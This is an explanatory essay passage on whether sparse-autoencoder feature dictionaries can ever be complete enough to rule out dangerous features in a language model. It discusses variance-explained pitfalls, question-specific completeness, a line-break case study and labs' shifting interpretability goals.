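Grouping latents into a hierarchy could greatly reduce the number of labels a person has to read to find one. If every category has ten subcategories, seven levels are enough to organise 10 million latents. Someone who knows what she is looking for can find the right latent by reading ten labels at each level and choosing one, which means reading 70 labels in total.

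Someone who wants to show that nothing dangerous is there has a harder task. She can skip a branch only if a check at the top would have revealed any danger underneath. Carrots and hemlock belong to the same plant family, so a botanist certifying a garden as safe can't approve the whole family after looking at a few carrots. Similarly, if one in 10,000 examples of a broad parent latent is dangerous, reading 20 at random would miss the danger 99.8 per cent of the time.

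The botanist could put a warning on the family because it contains hemlock, so that later visitors would know where to look, but somebody has to find the hemlock first. Similarly, a hierarchy makes it much faster to search a list that researchers have already checked, but they still have to check it. Absorption adds to the difficulty, because a search that starts from "dog" may never reach "greyhound".

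A hierarchy is still useful when time is limited, because an inspector could look at latents for chemistry and computer security before those for punctuation. This would probably uncover more problems than choosing latents at random, but it relies on her guess about where the problems are, and the original argument was supposed to work without such guesses.

### Measuring what the list leaves out

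Researchers could also accept that a list is incomplete and set an upper bound on how much is missing. The usual measure is variance explained, the share of the variation in the activations that a dictionary can reconstruct.

Larger dictionaries leave out less, but the improvement can be slow. A GPT-2 dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained with 49,152 latents still had 44 per cent of the squared error of one with 768, despite being 64 times as large.

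The result also depends on the text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), sparse autoencoders trained for a particular domain explained about 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance than the general-purpose ones in Gemma Scope. A dictionary trained on medical text might capture what the model does with medical questions very well but miss much of what it does with computer code. Anyone estimating how much a list leaves out therefore needs to specify which texts the estimate covers.

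Even an excellent score can be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few activation values are enormous. These can put nearly all the variance along a single direction. If that direction accounts for a share $w$ of the variance, the total unexplained share is

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

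where $U_{\text{main}}$ is the share of variance unexplained along the main direction, and $U_{\text{rest}}$ is the share unexplained everywhere else. Let the main direction contain 99.9 per cent of the variance, and let a dictionary reconstruct it perfectly but miss a third of the rest. The total unexplained is then 0.1 per cent of a third, or about 0.03 per cent. The dictionary scores 99.97 per cent, even though it misses a third of everything outside one direction.

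Real figures can be almost this extreme. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's dictionaries explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but failed to explain 33 per cent of the variance outside the main direction. Across the models they tested, that unexplained share ranged from 12 to 33 per cent. They trained the dictionaries on only 5 million tokens, so better-trained ones might miss less. The effect is also much smaller in some public dictionaries, such as Gemma Scope 2, where the unexplained share outside the main direction was about 2.1 times the overall unexplained share.

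The same problem arises when people check the most important latents first to save time. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one damaged the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a dictionary trained from a different random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. This was because different dictionaries used different combinations of latents to reconstruct the same dominant direction. When the researchers handled that direction separately, between 73 and 99.5 per cent of the top 50 had a match, depending on the model. Starting with the top-ranked latents then worked much better, although only 44 to 68 per cent of latents across whole dictionaries had a match.

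An average can also hide a rare failure. If a dictionary that leaves 10 per cent of the variance unexplained starts to miss everything on one typical text in a million, the unexplained share rises only to about 10.00009 per cent. Nobody would notice, but that text might be the one on which the model does something dangerous. A claim about every input would need a limit on the error that holds for every input. Researchers would also need to know how much an error of that size could change what the model does, because a small change in the activations can have a large effect.

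### Completeness for one question

The most promising substitute is to ask whether a list is complete for a particular question. Let $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ be how the list describes an activation $\mathbf{x}$, and let $B(\mathbf{x})$ be the behaviour we care about. The list is complete for that behaviour, over a stated set of inputs, if

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}') \;\Rightarrow\; B(\mathbf{x}) = B(\mathbf{x}')$$

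Whenever the list describes two activations the same way, the model behaves the same way for both. The list therefore includes every distinction that changes the model's behaviour, though it may also include many that don't.

If every breed makes "barked" more likely by the same amount, "dog" could be enough for a question about barking, but not for one about racing if greyhounds have an extra effect on "raced". A researcher can test whether a list is complete by looking for two texts that have the same description but lead to different behaviour, since one such pair shows that the list is incomplete.

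A question can also determine how coarse the description should be. If we group activations together exactly when they lead to the same behaviour, the grouping is complete, and any coarser one would combine activations that lead to different behaviours. So each exact question has one coarsest complete grouping, which the model determines once the analyst has chosen the question.

If we allow small errors, there may no longer be a single coarsest grouping. Suppose that a model gives "barked" probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 after three texts, and that we ignore differences of up to 0.05. We can group the first text with the second, or the second with the third, but we can't group all three because the first and third differ by 0.08. These two groupings are equally coarse, and the question gives no reason to prefer either.

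The coarsest grouping may also explain very little. For a question about line breaks, it would put every activation that leads to a new line in one group and all the others in another. This grouping is complete, but it only restates the behaviour. A useful list also has to include the intermediate variables that show how the model produces the behaviour.

Gurnee and colleagues came fairly close to this for line breaks. If the limit is 50 characters, the line already has 42, and the next word needs nine more, including the space before it, the model should start a new line. They found latents for the current count, the line width, the number of characters remaining, and whether the next word would fit. Replacing the model's record of the current count with the record for a different count changed where the model broke the line. Removing that record had a large effect on predictions only when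 the correct next token was a new line.

Even for such a simple behaviour, they don't claim to have found everything. They left out, for example, how the model handles uncertainty about its own count and what it does when line widths vary within a document. A list of features for deception would be much harder to complete, because people disagree about what counts as deception and can't easily produce a full range of examples.

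We can make a list of features complete for a question only if someone has asked that question. This works for known problems, but the original argument was meant to cover unknown ones as well. Asking about every behaviour at once would include the unknown problems, but the list would then need every distinction that affects any output, which brings back the original problem of listing everything.

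### Catalogues and understanding

Smith also argues that a complete catalogue of features might not amount to understanding. He compares the project to that of Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name and can't see that this is the opposite of a number system.

Funes's list of numbers is as complete as ours, but his names don't show how the numbers are related, which makes arithmetic harder. Someone who uses ordinary digits can add any two numbers by knowing the 100 sums of two digits and the rule for carrying. With separate, unrelated names for 1,000 numbers, Funes would need a table of a million sums, and the table wouldn't help him add the next number he named.

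A large dictionary can have the same fault. It may contain separate latents for thousands of situations without showing what the model does with them or what they have in common. At the extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every data point is just a memory like that of Funes. Smith thinks a more precise catalogue could even hinder understanding, especially if it doesn't record how the model uses each feature.

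The study of line breaks gives this objection some support. Gurnee and colleagues say that describing the model through separate latents imposes a "complexity tax", because it breaks one simple structure into many pieces. Part of the calculation became much easier to follow when they looked at the curves instead. The model has one curve for the number of characters used and another for the width of the line, and some attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other when the end of the line is near. A list of latents and their interactions can describe the same process, but it makes the process's simplicity hard to see.

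The study also shows why a list is useful. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study the behaviour without latents and made little progress, because they didn't know which quantities to look for. The latents revealed, for instance, that the model tracked the line's width separately from the number of characters used. Labels alone weren't enough, since dozens of latents seemed to be vaguely about new lines, and the researchers had to test them on specially prepared text to find out what each one did.

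The best defence of partial lists is that a researcher needs to find only one dangerous feature to show that a model has any, although she would need a complete list to show that it has none. Suppose that a model has three dangerous features, and that a list has an independent 60 per cent chance of including each. The chance that it includes at least one is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent, but the chance that it includes all three is only about 22 per cent. In practice the chances may not be independent, because a dictionary that misses one rare feature may well miss others, but a partial list could still reveal one dangerous feature without ruling out others.

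Smith accepts this defence. He doubts exhaustive guarantees, but thinks features may be perfectly good for finding examples of worrying behaviour. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for a similar purpose. A partial list can suggest a question nobody had thought to ask, and researchers can then try to make a more complete list for that question.

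### Choosing a width and a goal

Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary's width to suit the task, such as detecting a property, making a model forget something, or steering what it writes. A team that wants to stop a model from writing about dogs might do best with a small dictionary that has one broad "dog" latent, but it will need a larger dictionary to stop the model from confusing greyhounds with whippets.

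Trying several widths to find the best one is reasonable when success is easy to measure. The dog team can count how often the model still mentions dogs. A team looking for unknown dangers has no such score, so it can't tell which width is best. It would probably do better to search dictionaries of several widths, since a danger hidden inside a broad latent in one might have its own latent in another. But finding nothing in any of them wouldn't show that the model is safe.

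The large laboratories have also described more limited goals. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that the company wanted to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems with models by 2027. This is much less demanding than checking every feature. Later that year, Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote that getting any true and understandable description of a model's computation was a victory, and asked for methods that could find larger structures automatically.

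Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved further from the original plan. In March 2025 it said it was giving sparse autoencoder research lower priority, partly because simple linear probes had done better at detecting harmful requests. In December it described a wider shift away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards practical problems where it could measure progress. These decisions about how to spend researchers' time suggest that neither laboratory is relying on a complete list of features to make its models safe, though they don't show that such a list is impossible.
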